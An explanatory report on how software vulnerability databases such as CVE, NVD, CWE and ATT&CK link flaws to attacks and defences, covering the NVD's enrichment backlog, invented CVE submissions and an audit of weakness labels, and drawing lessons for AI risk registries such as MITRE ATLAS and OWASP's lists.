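# Linking AI risks to attacks and defences: lessons from software vulnerability databases

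## How software flaws and AI risks are catalogued

A vulnerability database is a public catalogue of known security flaws in software. The best known is the list kept by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which has given flaws common identifiers since 1999 so that vendors, researchers and defenders can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. Related catalogues describe the kinds of mistake that cause flaws, the ways attackers exploit them and the defences that might help, and each contains references to some of the others. In principle, a defender can follow these references from a single flaw to a possible defence.

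AI risk registries are much younger. The term covers any maintained catalogue of AI hazards, incidents, attack techniques or mitigations. A hazard is a way an AI system can lead to harm, with or without an attacker. A technique is a method an attacker uses to bring about an effect, and a mitigation is a measure meant to prevent a hazard or technique, or to reduce its effect. A link between entries is a recorded statement of how one relates to another. Software security has long made such links, with mixed success, and the easiest way to see how they work is to follow one flaw through all of them.

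### One flaw and its record

Git LFS is an add-on that handles large files for the version-control program Git. It has to start other programs, such as `git.exe`, and on Windows it looks for them in the folders listed in a system setting called PATH. From version 2.12.1, if none of those folders contained the program it needed, Git LFS passed an empty name to a library of the Go programming language. Because of a bug, the library then looked in the current folder for a file called `..exe` and ran it. An attacker could therefore prepare a repository (a project folder under Git's control) containing `..exe` and a decoy `git.exe`. Anyone who used Git LFS on that repository, on a Windows machine without Git in its PATH, would run the attacker's code.

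Whoever finds a flaw like this reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers and write the first record. Many CNAs are vendors recording flaws in their own products; others are research groups, national response teams or bug-bounty firms. By its 25th anniversary the CVE Program had more than 400 CNAs in 40 countries. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the MITRE corporation maintains the programme, and the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, roughly, as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, two problems that developers could fix independently should probably get separate records, while two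 conditions that cause harm only in combination share one.

The CNA for Git LFS was GitHub, the code-hosting company. According to the copy of the record at GCVE (2022), GitHub reserved the number CVE-2022-24826 in February 2022 and published the record on 19 April. A CVE record is the public entry for one known flaw in one or more products. This one is fairly detailed, with a long description, a severity score, a weakness type, references to GitHub's advisory and a remedy, which is to upgrade to version 3.1.3. However, the field for affected versions mistakenly lists only 3.1.3, the version with the fix.

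### What the National Vulnerability Database adds

The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE records, usually within an hour; this record took about forty minutes. NIST's staff then add details to some of the records, which is called enrichment. They read the references, search the web for other public material, and assign a weakness type, a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. A second staff member checks the result before it is published. NIST once aimed to enrich every record, but because of the growing volume of submissions it now enriches by priority (NIST, 2026).

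The product list uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard format for product names and versions that lets a program compare them with an organisation's inventory. NIST's entry for the Git LFS flaw correctly covers every version from 2.12.1 up to, but not including, 3.1.3, which fixes the error in GitHub's version field. A scanner relying on GitHub's field alone would have flagged patched machines and missed the vulnerable ones.

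The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on a handful of judgements about it. GitHub judged that an attacker could exploit this flaw over a network without the victim's help, and scored it 9.8, "critical". NIST judged that the attack happens locally and requires the victim to take part, and scored it 7.8, "high". For a flaw of this sort, CVSS adds a score for impact to a score for ease of exploitation and rounds the total up. Both organisations scored impact at 5.9, but GitHub's judgements gave 3.9 for ease of exploitation and NIST's gave 1.8. NIST's assessment looks closer to the description, since somebody has to run Git LFS on the malicious repository before anything happens, but GitHub's score is still displayed beside NIST's.

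The weakness type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause flaws. Each entry describes a type of error that thousands of products might share and includes advice to developers on avoiding it. NIST chooses from a reduced list of these types that it drew up with MITRE's CWE team. NIST's *CVE-2022-24826 Detail* shows that NIST and GitHub both chose CWE-426, "Untrusted Search Path".

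### From the weakness to a defence

The catalogues above describe flaws in software, and two others, also from MITRE, describe how attackers exploit those flaws. The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) describes general methods of attack and links them to the weaknesses they exploit. ATT&CK describes techniques that real attackers use against computer systems, groups them by the attacker's immediate goal, and lists mitigations for them.

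CWE-426 has a link to the attack pattern CAPEC-38, as CVE Find's *CWE-426*, a copy of MITRE's entry, shows. In this pattern an attacker gets a malicious file into the places where a program looks for its components, so that a familiar command starts the wrong thing. MITRE's *CAPEC-38* in turn has links to two ATT&CK techniques. One is T1574.007, in which the attacker plants a program in a folder that comes early in the PATH, ahead of the folder holding the genuine one. MITRE's *Hijack Execution Flow* (2020), the page for that technique, lists malware and hacking tools that have made use of it, ways of detecting it, and three mitigations:

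- auditing systems for insecure path settings (M1047)
- using application control to block unapproved programs (M1038)
- restricting who can write to system folders (M1022)

That completes the chain. Far fewer flaws have one than this example might suggest.

| Catalogue | Maintainer | What one entry is | Entry for the Git LFS flaw | Links recorded in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | MITRE, with CNAs writing most records | A known flaw in one or more products | CVE-2022-24826 | To CWE |
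| NVD | NIST | A republished CVE record, sometimes enriched | The same number | To CWE and to product names (CPE) |
| CWE | MITRE | A type of mistake | CWE-426 | To CAPEC, and to a few CVE records as examples |
| CAPEC | MITRE | A general method of attack | CAPEC-38 | To CWE and ATT&CK |
| ATT&CK | MITRE | A technique that real attackers use | T1574.007 | To mitigations |

Each step in the table is a direct link, but nobody recorded a link from the Git LFS flaw to T1574.007 or to application control, so a reader has to infer those links by following the steps. Othman, Rimawi and colleagues (2025), in *From Attack Descriptions to Vulnerabilities*, found no explicit links between ATT&CK's techniques and either CWE or CVE, and had to connect them through CAPEC. Links from CVE to CWE are also more complete than links in the other direction. A CVE record normally names its weakness type, whereas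 a CWE entry lists only a few example flaws, and MITRE warns that the list is incomplete.

An inferred link is also weaker than the links that make it up. The technique at the end of this chain depends on a planted file in a PATH folder. The Git LFS flaw depends on a planted file in the repository, and it applies only when no PATH folder contains the program, so the two are loosely related at best. CAPEC-38 leads equally to T1574.009, which exploits file paths that lack quotation marks and has nothing to do with Git LFS. Of the three mitigations, application control would have helped because it can block an unknown `..exe`. Write protection on system folders would have done little, since the malicious file arrives with the project that the user downloaded.

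The upgrade, which is the remedy that removes the flaw, appears at the start of the chain, in GitHub's description. Almost every stage has advice, each for a different group, and the advice on the last page is the most general. The CVE record lists the version users should install. The weakness entries include advice for programmers, who should call other programs by their full path. CAPEC has advice for designers, who should grant as few privileges as possible, and ATT&CK has advice for whoever runs the machines.

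GitHub and NIST agree on CWE-426, but the choice of weakness type is less settled than their agreement implies. According to MITRE's mapping notes, reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-427 Detail* (2006), people often misuse CWE-426 and the closely related CWE-427, "Uncontrolled Search Path Element". CWE-426 applies when the attacker controls the search path, and CWE-427 when the attacker cannot change the path but can write to a location on it. The Git LFS attacker supplies files without changing the PATH setting, which seems closer to CWE-427, and the CWE-427 entry uses this flaw as a worked example. The ambiguity does no harm here because both weaknesses are linked to CAPEC-38.

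An error in the same entry did cause trouble. Its list of example flaws describes the Git LFS problem accurately but gives the number as CVE-2022-4826, one digit short. That number belongs to a cross-site scripting flaw in a WordPress plugin, which the CVE Program's *Simple Tooltips < 2.1.4* (2023) records under a different weakness type, CWE-79. Othman and colleagues assembled their chains by following the numbers on MITRE's pages, so they printed the WordPress plugin as their worked example of a flaw that an attacker could exploit through T1574.007. They also included it in the data against which they scored their language models. The mismatch is obvious when the two descriptions are read side by side, but a program that follows only identifiers would not detect it.

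### The main AI registries

CVE gives one number to one flaw in a named product, and no AI registry does quite the same. A flaw in AI software can get a CVE record if it meets the programme's definition, but many AI hazards need no attacker and do not fit that definition. AI registries differ considerably in what they count as an entry, which affects what their entries can be linked to.

ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, is the most similar to the catalogues above. Like ATT&CK, it is organised by attackers' goals and techniques. Its entry for prompt injection, for example, covers attacks that insert instructions into the text a language model reads. Techniques are linked to mitigations and to case studies, many of them real incidents. ATLAS is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports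 that a project begun in 2024 with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike has helped to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. ATLAS now has a new release every month, and users can filter its techniques by maturity to separate established threats from emerging ones.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, updated in 2025, is closer to a survey of research. It defines terms, classifies attacks and discusses mitigations, and it links mostly to the scientific literature, with over 400 references. It sorts attacks by the type of system under attack, predictive or generative, and then by what the attacker wants. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) point out in *Securing AI Systems* that a drawback of this scheme is that the same attack can appear several times. Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers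 with the model itself, has three identifiers, and the entries for indirect prompt injection and for misaligned outputs describe identical attacks under different objectives.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, publishes similar lists for AI. Its list for applications built on language models includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and leakage of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Each entry covers a broad category of risk, with example scenarios and preventive measures, and some refer to ATLAS techniques. Kiribuchi and colleagues find the list clear and practical but note that it gives little detail about what an attacker must be able to do or how an attack works technically. A separate OWASP list covers agents, which are AI systems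 that use tools to carry out tasks with some independence. It adds risks such as the hijacking of an agent's goals and the misuse of its tools, and refers back to the language-model list.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has a much broader scope. Its researchers extract risks from published frameworks and reports, then classify each one by cause (a human or an AI, on purpose or not, before or after deployment) and by domain, such as discrimination, misinformation or the safety of AI systems. Each entry records a risk as described in an earlier document and links mainly to that document.

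Each entry in the AI Incident Database is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Each incident is linked to press reports and other accounts, and to the organisations that allegedly developed or deployed the system. Researchers have also classified some incidents under several separate schemes.

These registries have no chain of links between them like the one from CVE to ATT&CK. Outsiders often make the connections that do exist. Kiribuchi and colleagues, at Japan's AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, listed eleven types of attack and matched them by hand to both NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. As of mid-2025, they could find no counterpart in ATLAS for prompt stealing or for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker uses further training to make a model misbehave. NIST's taxonomy had no entry for adversarial fine-tuning or code injection. ATLAS has had many releases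 since, so some of those gaps may have closed, but a table of matches made by hand goes out of date with each release.

Most people who open one of these catalogues have a particular system in mind, perhaps a customer-service chatbot or an agent with access to the company's email. They want to know what can go wrong, how it would be done, and what they can do about it, and they don't much care which kind of entry tells them. For a software flaw with a full chain, they can start in one place and follow the links. For an AI system, they may have to look up the risk in OWASP's list or the MIT repository, find the technique in ATLAS, and judge for themselves whether the two belong together.

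## Planning how many records can be linked

Making links and keeping them correct takes time, so a registry's staff hours limit how many good links it can have. The NVD's analysts kept up with new flaws until early 2024 and have been behind ever since. Government auditors have examined the NVD's figures in detail, which makes the database unusually useful to anyone planning a registry of AI risks.

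### How the NVD fell behind

The analysts who enrich NVD records are contractors, almost all from one company. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), a larger company bought that contractor in January 2021. Only small businesses could hold the contract, so the firm could no longer compete for its renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 and needed a replacement by February 2024, but they did not have a new contract until May. CISA had paid nearly $3.8 million towards the NVD in the 2023 financial year, about half the database's funding, and did not renew that support for 2024. Enrichment practically stopped in February 2024, and the new team did not finish its training until November.

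NIST announced an unrealistic deadline of the end of September 2024 for clearing the backlog. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June and more kept arriving, so the auditors calculated that NIST had to process about 6,200 a month. Through the end of 2025, it processed no more than 5,000 in any month. The auditors estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300 a month. By the end of 2025, the backlog was over 27,000 records, and NIST had not announced a new date for clearing it.

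NIST spent some of its effort on work of doubtful value. Two of the four enrichment tasks, scoring severity and listing affected products, took an estimated 80% of the time. Yet nearly 80% of the organisations submitting CVE records already supplied a severity score. The auditors had two of their own specialists score 69 flaws independently, and the two agreed on every component of the score for only eight of them. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and double-check each score. That reply is fair, since the test didn't measure how consistent NIST's own analysts are, but the test does show how much the scores depend on judgement. The product lists were harder to give up, because CISA stopped making them in December 2024 and left NIST as the only government source.

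CISA began its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. NIST could have used the results straight away, but it held off because its system could not show which organisation had supplied a piece of data, and it did not want CISA's work to appear as its own. Fixing this took until March 2025. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the two agencies, which used the same contractor, did the same task on the same record at least 21,000 times. An AI registry can avoid this problem with little effort by recording from the start who made each link, so that it can use outside work without vouching for it.

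Setting priorities did not solve the problem either. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and NIST's analysts were supposed to enrich those first. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General looked at 226 of these flaws and found that NIST did not enrich 34% of them within one weekday. The auditors chose that limit themselves. NIST had told its analysts which records to enrich first but had not given them a deadline.

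Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, draws on experience of collecting vulnerabilities since 1993 and is sceptical that more money or more goodwill would solve the problem. By Jericho's account, the NVD's budget rose from about $1.0 million in 2015 to $6.1 million in 2019, several times what most commercial databases spend, yet it produced worse data. A handful of volunteers kept the Open Source Vulnerability Database going for a decade. It then found commercial support but still closed to the public. Jericho also describes arguments over a single entry that occupied half a team for days or weeks, which a plan based on average times would not allow for.

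### What NIST changed in April 2026

Submissions of CVE records rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up with submissions. On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritises flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact, including those that attackers are already exploiting and those in software it defines as critical. It still lists every other flaw in the NVD, but marks it "lowest priority" and sets no date for enriching it. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, so users can email to request enrichment of a particular record, which NIST will do if it has the resources.

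NIST also cut the work it does on each record. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has provided one. NIST's analysts used to re-analyse every modified record, but now they re-analyse an enriched record only when they are aware that a change materially affects what they added.

NIST moved all the backlogged records that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It may still enrich some of them under the new criteria. The move sharply reduced the number of overdue records without enriching any of them.

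For the Git LFS flaw, for example, NIST's analysts corrected GitHub's list of affected versions and added a lower severity score. If the same record arrived today, GitHub's score would probably be the only one. The version error would also stay uncorrected unless the flaw met the priority criteria or somebody asked.

### The volume of records in 2026

The new policy came just before a much larger increase. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to about 47,800 CVE records in 2025, or 3,980 a month. From January to November 2026 there were about 106,000, or 9,640 a month, with roughly 17,000 each in October and November. Other counts differ slightly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing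 to people searching for flaws with AI. Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, accounts for only 442 of the records.

Forecasters underestimated the number of records in 2026. In May the auditors projected more than 60,000 for the year. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September CVEForecast.org was projecting 96,000. The actual total had passed that figure by mid-November. A plan based on 2025's intake would have covered less than half of the 2026 records.

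On 12 August, NIST published a request for information on the future of the NVD, with 30 questions about automation and the use of AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). It asks, among other things, whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough (ANSI, 2026, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*). Comments closed on 13 October. One response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, argues that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management and proposes four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. NIST had already started automating before comments closed, and its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a September session on the early results of an enrichment workflow run by AI agents.

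To improve CVE records, CISA said in 2025 that it would let more organisations add data to them after publication. Its September 2026 framework covers the CVE programme's governance, participants, technical infrastructure and record content. Mascellino lists some of the framework's suggested measures, including the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often records need correcting after publication. The framework sets no targets or deadlines. An AI registry could use both measures, but a low correction rate might only mean that nobody is checking the records.

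### A simple model of the backlog

A registry can estimate whether it will keep up by treating its unlinked entries as a queue:

B(t) = max(0, B(t−1) + A(t) − C(t))

Here B(t) is the backlog at the end of month t, A(t) is the number of entries that arrive during the month, and C(t) is the number that staff can process. The maximum only stops the backlog from falling below zero.

*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to compare a person with the paper's own AI tool for choosing a flaw's weakness type. Three people with security knowledge took a median of 251 seconds per record. The tool took 61.7 seconds but missed the hand-checked answer in 15 of 100 test cases. With a budget of 160 hours (576,000 seconds) a month, a person can label about 2,295 records and the tool about 9,335. The comparison starts from the backlog of 27,000 records at the end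 of 2025.

Nong and colleagues used an arrival rate of 3,500 records a month. That figure appears to be the 42,000 records NIST enriched in 2025 divided by twelve. More records than that were published, about 3,980 a month. The table below uses published records, first at the 2025 rate and then at two rates from 2026.

| Arrivals per month | Person: change per month | Person: backlog after a year | AI tool: change per month | AI tool: backlog after a year |
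|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,980 (2025 average) | +1,685 | 47,000 | −5,355 | 0 (cleared in the sixth month) |
| 9,640 (average, January to November 2026) | +7,345 | 115,000 | +305 | 31,000 |
| 17,000 (October and November 2026) | +14,705 | 203,000 | +7,665 | 119,000 |

The tool, but not one person, would clear the backlog at the 2025 rate. Neither would keep up at the average rate for 2026. With the actual monthly figures for 2026 instead of the average, the tool cuts the backlog from 27,000 to about 5,900 by the end of June. A manager would then reasonably have expected to finish by autumn, but the backlog is back above 30,000 by the end of November.

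The 160 hours make sense for a person, but software can run day and night. A single copy of the tool running continuously could label over 42,000 records a month, well above even the November intake. The limit is then how many labels people can check, and Nong and colleagues say that the tool still needs human oversight. One reviewer checking 17,000 records in 160 hours would have 34 seconds for each, about a seventh of the time the study's human labellers needed to choose a label from scratch. It's hard to believe that anyone could read an advisory and a patch that quickly, so a registry that adopts such a tool probably has to check a sample of the labels and publish the error rate.

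This calculation covers only weakness labels. Full enrichment also includes the severity scores and product lists that took most of the analysts' time at NIST. The timings come from flaws in open-source software with a public fix, and other kinds of flaw could take more or less time. Analysts also have other duties, and the auditors found those at NIST answering emails and helping with another programme. A registry that has been running for a few months should therefore use its measured monthly output for C(t) instead of estimating it from labelling times and working hours, as here.

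AI registries are far smaller than the NVD, but linking can take more work per entry than labelling. A labeller chooses one weakness type from a list, while someone linking hazards to techniques has to consider pairs. With 500 hazards and 100 techniques, there are 50,000 pairs, and each new technique adds another 500. At half a minute per pair, checking one new technique against every hazard takes about four hours. Most pairs are obviously unrelated and a good search tool would remove them, but reviewers would then consider only the pairs it left in.

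### Choosing what to link

If more entries arrive than staff can link, a registry can link them all late, link a selected subset well, or ask submitters to add the links. Each choice distorts the data in a different way.

Linking every record in order of arrival is fair, because no one has to predict which entries will matter. Once an entry is old enough, a missing link has nothing to do with how important somebody thought it was. But with 27,000 records waiting and 2,295 processed each month, a new record waits nearly a year. After another year at the 2025 rate of arrivals, the wait would be about 21 months. Recent entries therefore have the fewest links, and they may well differ from old ones. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers found AI changing the types of flaw that people discover as well as the pace. Someone counting links in such a registry would see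 older kinds of attack well covered and newer kinds apparently without defences. This is a serious drawback for AI, where the systems change every few months.

NIST has chosen to do part of the work well by reducing A(t), the number of records it undertakes to process, because it couldn't raise C(t) fast enough. This can save a lot of work. According to VulnCheck's figures in Cornelißen, attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%. At the average rate for 2026, that would be about 135 records a month, and one person could give them all a weakness label in under ten hours. However, exploitation usually comes to light after publication, so a registry that waits for evidence of it will always be documenting attacks that have already happened.

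Choosing which records to link first also produces false patterns. If an AI registry links severe hazards to mitigations before mild ones, an analyst who compares the two groups will find more known mitigations for severe hazards. That difference could come entirely from the order in which the registry linked them. If staff prioritise incidents with heavy press coverage, the links will be good for famous chatbots and poor for less publicised systems, such as a benefits agency's scoring system. Letting users request links, as NIST does, favours users who know enough to make a request.

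The registry can correct for its selection of entries with fairly little work. Each month, it can draw a random sample from the entries it did not select and link those with the same care. Linking 100 entries at 251 seconds each would take about seven hours. An analyst could then estimate the share of all unselected entries that could have a given kind of link, to within about ten percentage points either way. Over a year, the sample would reach 1,200 entries and the margin would shrink to about three points.

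Submitters often know the product best, and their capacity grows with the number of submissions. A vendor can base its assessment on its own unpublished information, which NIST's analysts cannot do. But the quality of submitters' work varies widely. Nong and colleagues compared weakness labels in the NVD with the evidence in the code and grouped the results by the organisation that had issued the record. For Wordfence, which specialises in WordPress security, 84% of labels matched exactly, compared with 39% for Red Hat. Some of this gap is probably due to the kinds of flaw each deals with, because flaws in web applications are easier to label than errors in memory handling. Submitters also need tools and clear formats. Even large vendors had trouble writing product lists to NIST's standard, and the analysts had to redo them.

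Submitters may also have an interest in how a record is linked. NIST's officials told the auditors that vendors' severity scores might be biased, but did not provide evidence. The bias could be stronger with AI, because a developer who links an incident to "misuse by the user" rather than to a fault in the model is also assigning responsibility. The resulting data would be most detailed for organisations with the staff to fill in forms, and sparse for reports from outsiders.

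For most AI registries, linking a chosen part of the records well and adding a random sample looks like the best of these options. The MIT repository takes its entries from published documents and the AI Incident Database relies heavily on press reports, so there is often no vendor who could do the linking. ATLAS develops its entries with companies, so it could ask its contributors to do more of the work.

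### Checking entries before linking them

Capacity also depends on keeping out entries for flaws that don't exist. In late July 2026, a new GitHub repository published advisories for dozens of supposed flaws, many of them in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The supposed flaws already had CVE numbers, and some had critical severity scores. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog examined six of them. One advisory placed the error on lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. Another placed it in a function that did not exist in the version listed. The researchers ran the attack code from each advisory against the real software, and none of it worked.

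Berger concludes that 54 of the 55 advisories from this account were AI inventions, and that the other described a real bug with unverified details. The claim that the 54 were invented is well supported, especially for the six, but the evidence that AI wrote them is weaker because it comes largely from a commercial detector of AI-generated text. On 31 July, Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch.

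By then the records had made work for other people. Nair (2026) opened a ticket for one of them at Red Hat on 28 July, and a maintainer, Petr Khartskhaev, had to study the code before closing the ticket as "completely bogus" less than five hours later. An invented flaw with a critical score is particularly wasteful because it goes to the front of any queue sorted by severity.

Coopersmith explains that most organisations issuing CVE numbers for other people's software work on an honour system. They often lack the money, or the software itself, to reproduce what a submitter describes. A poster on the SQLite (2026) forum complained that MITRE accepts records without validation but insists on validation before removing bad ones.

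Several of the warning signs Berger lists are easy for a program to check:

- the advisory cites a function or line number that does not exist in the named version
- it has no link to a code change that fixes the flaw
- the affected versions in the record contradict the description

Berger also treats silence from the software's maintainers about a flaw as a warning sign. That test needs care, because a vendor may ignore or deny a real problem, and a registry that requires the vendor's agreement will miss those cases. Using an AI-text detector to reject reports would be worse, because if AI now helps to find most new flaws, many genuine reports will contain AI-written text.

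Most checks on code do not apply to AI hazards. Outsiders cannot look up a line number in a commercial model, the developer may have changed the model since the event, and the same prompt can give different answers on different days. A registry can still ask for the exact model and date, the full exchange, and how many attempts the result took. It could then try to reproduce a few reports each month, starting with the most serious claims. Where reproduction isn't possible, a second independent account is a reasonable minimum before anyone spends hours linking the report.

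### Redoing links when a catalogue changes

Links also go out of date when the catalogue at the other end changes. For example, version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, split the tactic (attacker's goal) Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). It also introduced sub-techniques for attacks on industrial systems and withdrew nine existing techniques for such attacks in favour of new entries. "Default Credentials", for instance, became a sub-technique of "Insecure Credentials".

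How much work this causes depends on the type of change. When MITRE replaces an entry, it marks the old one "revoked" and names the replacement, so a program can redirect the link. Somebody should still check that the new entry means the same thing. "Spoof Reporting Message" is now "Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message", and an unauthorised message need not be a spoofed one. If an entry has no replacement, MITRE marks it "deprecated", and a person has to find a new target or remove the link. Because the Defense Evasion tactic was split, any outside record that pointed to it as a whole now has two possible destinations, and only somebody who knows why the link was made can choose between them.

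Deprecated techniques can return. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20, released on 13 October, restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had been absent since version 11. A registry that had deleted its links to that technique, rather than marking them inactive, would have to recreate them.

The queue model can include this work as an extra term, R(t), for the links that need another look:

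B(t) = max(0, B(t−1) + A(t) + R(t) − C(t))

Unlike new arrivals, R(t) grows with the number of links already in the registry. If a registry has 10,000 links to a catalogue that is updated monthly, as ATLAS now is, and each release affects 5% of them, it has 500 links to review each month. If each review takes as long as choosing a weakness label, 251 seconds, the reviews take 35 of the 160 hours one person works in a month. At about 46,000 links, they would take all 160 hours, leaving no time to add anything new. The 5% is an assumption, which a registry could replace with a measured figure after two or three releases. One way to limit R(t) is to stop routinely re-analysing modified records, as NIST has decided to do, but this leaves some errors in place.

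Storing the target catalogue's version number with every link helps staff keep the links up to date. MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release of ATT&CK, so a short program can check that list against the stored version numbers and pick out the links that need attention. Without the version number, staff have to recheck every link or risk missing an important change.

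## Choosing a category for each record

In the Git LFS example, somebody chose the weakness type CWE-426, which led to an attack pattern and then to mitigations. A different choice could have led to different attacks and defences. Researchers also use these labels to count kinds of flaw and to train security tools, so mistakes in the labels can carry over into that work. Nong and colleagues built the labelling tool from the backlog calculation mainly to find out how good the NVD's weakness labels are.

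### How the audit checked a label

One way to automate labelling is to train a program on records that already have labels. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, did this with flaws from 2022 and 2023. Their best model matched the NVD's weakness label for 70.9% of 36,325 flaws from 2024. That result measures how well a program can predict NVD labels, but it cannot show whether the labels are right, because repeating a common mistake in the labels counts as a correct prediction.

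The audit therefore started from MITRE's definitions instead. Nong and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of the 842 weakness types that MITRE allows for labelling as a profile with eight parts. The parts include the root cause, the conditions that trigger the flaw, the security rule it breaks, its effects, and the neighbouring weaknesses that people confuse it with. For each flaw, the tool then works through these steps:

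1. It collects the description, the advisory, the patch and the relevant source code, and sometimes runs a code scanner.
2. It builds a profile of the flaw with the same eight parts.
3. It compares the profiles part by part to get a short list of weakness types, and scores each from 0 to 100. Its instructions favour causes over consequences, and specific types over general ones.
4. If the result is uncertain, it looks for more evidence, for up to three rounds in all.
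5. If its choice differs from the NVD label, a model from another company judges the disagreement.

To test the first four steps, two of the researchers selected 100 flaws whose NVD label they agreed clearly captured the root cause. The tool chose the same label for 85 of them and a defensible one for seven more. A larger language model, given a single prompt and no way to gather evidence, matched the NVD label for 74. The test contained only easy cases, because the researchers had discarded every flaw with a doubtful label. In the full audit, the tool was wrong for 15.30% of flaws, about twice the 8% in this test.

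The researchers tested the fifth step on another 100 cases, 50 of which were real mislabels. The judging model correctly flagged 42 of the mislabels and wrongly flagged one of the other 50 labels.

### What the audit found

Nong and colleagues ran the tool on 15,556 flaws published between 2017 and 2026.

| Verdict on the NVD label | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the tool's choice | 7,732 | 49.70% |
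| Overlaps with the tool's choice | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| Defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 564 | 3.63% |
| Supported by the evidence; the tool was wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

The evidence did not contradict about 96% of the NVD's labels, so the first row does not mean that half of them are wrong. The 96% includes the second and third rows, 31.37% together, where a reasonable person could defend the label, and the last row, where the tool was at fault. The 49.70% probably understates how precise the labels are, because when two labels overlap, the NVD's may be the more specific one.

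The 3.63% also needs adjusting. Two researchers reviewed all 564 flagged labels by hand and confirmed 434 as wrong, which is 2.8% of the sample. The other 130 were false alarms. The false alarm rate was about 2% in both the test (1 of 50) and the audit (130 of roughly 7,400 disagreements where the NVD label was acceptable). But real mislabels were much rarer in the audit, so false alarms made up more of the flags. A registry that uses a tool to look for rare errors should expect this and set aside time for people to check what it flags.

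Other errors make the estimate too low. Nobody reviewed the labels that the tool passed. If it missed 16% of mislabels, as it did in the test, there would be about 80 more and the true share would be around 3.3%. The share could be higher still, because the audit counts an exact match when the tool makes the same mistake as the NVD label. Some wrong labels may also have been counted as defensible, because the judging model is instructed to accept a disagreement if the tool's own choice is clearly reasonable, before checking whether the NVD label is wrong.

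All of these flaws were in open-source software with a public fix on GitHub. Nearly half of the records came from GitHub as the CNA and another 23% from MITRE, so the averages mostly describe those two organisations. Commercial software rarely has a public patch, and most entries in AI registries don't have one either, so the audit cannot show whether their labels are better or worse.

Nong and colleagues conclude that labels have got worse over time, because the flagged share rose from 1–3% in 2017–2018 to 3–6% from 2021 onwards. The evidence for a steady decline in label quality is weak, because the flagged share was highest in 2019, at 6.06%, and was 3.09% in 2026. These yearly figures also include the false alarms.

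### Imprecise labels and wrong labels

An imprecise label is true of the flaw but less specific than the evidence allows, or describes it from another reasonable angle. A wrong label contradicts the evidence. Suppose a patch shows that a program read past the end of a memory buffer. CWE-119 would be imprecise because it covers memory-buffer errors in general, while CWE-787 would be wrong because it covers writing outside a buffer.

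Either label would do for somebody counting all memory errors, and somebody collecting out-of-bounds reads would miss the flaw with either one. But the wrong label also adds a false example to the collection of out-of-bounds writes, and somebody using that collection can't tell from the label that it's wrong. The general label at least makes it obvious that there is more to find out.

Many imprecise labels come from ignoring MITRE's instructions. In the audit, 2,536 flaws had types that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labelling, such as "Improper Input Validation" (CWE-20). The tool could not choose these types, so these labels could never count as exact matches, but the evidence rarely contradicted them.

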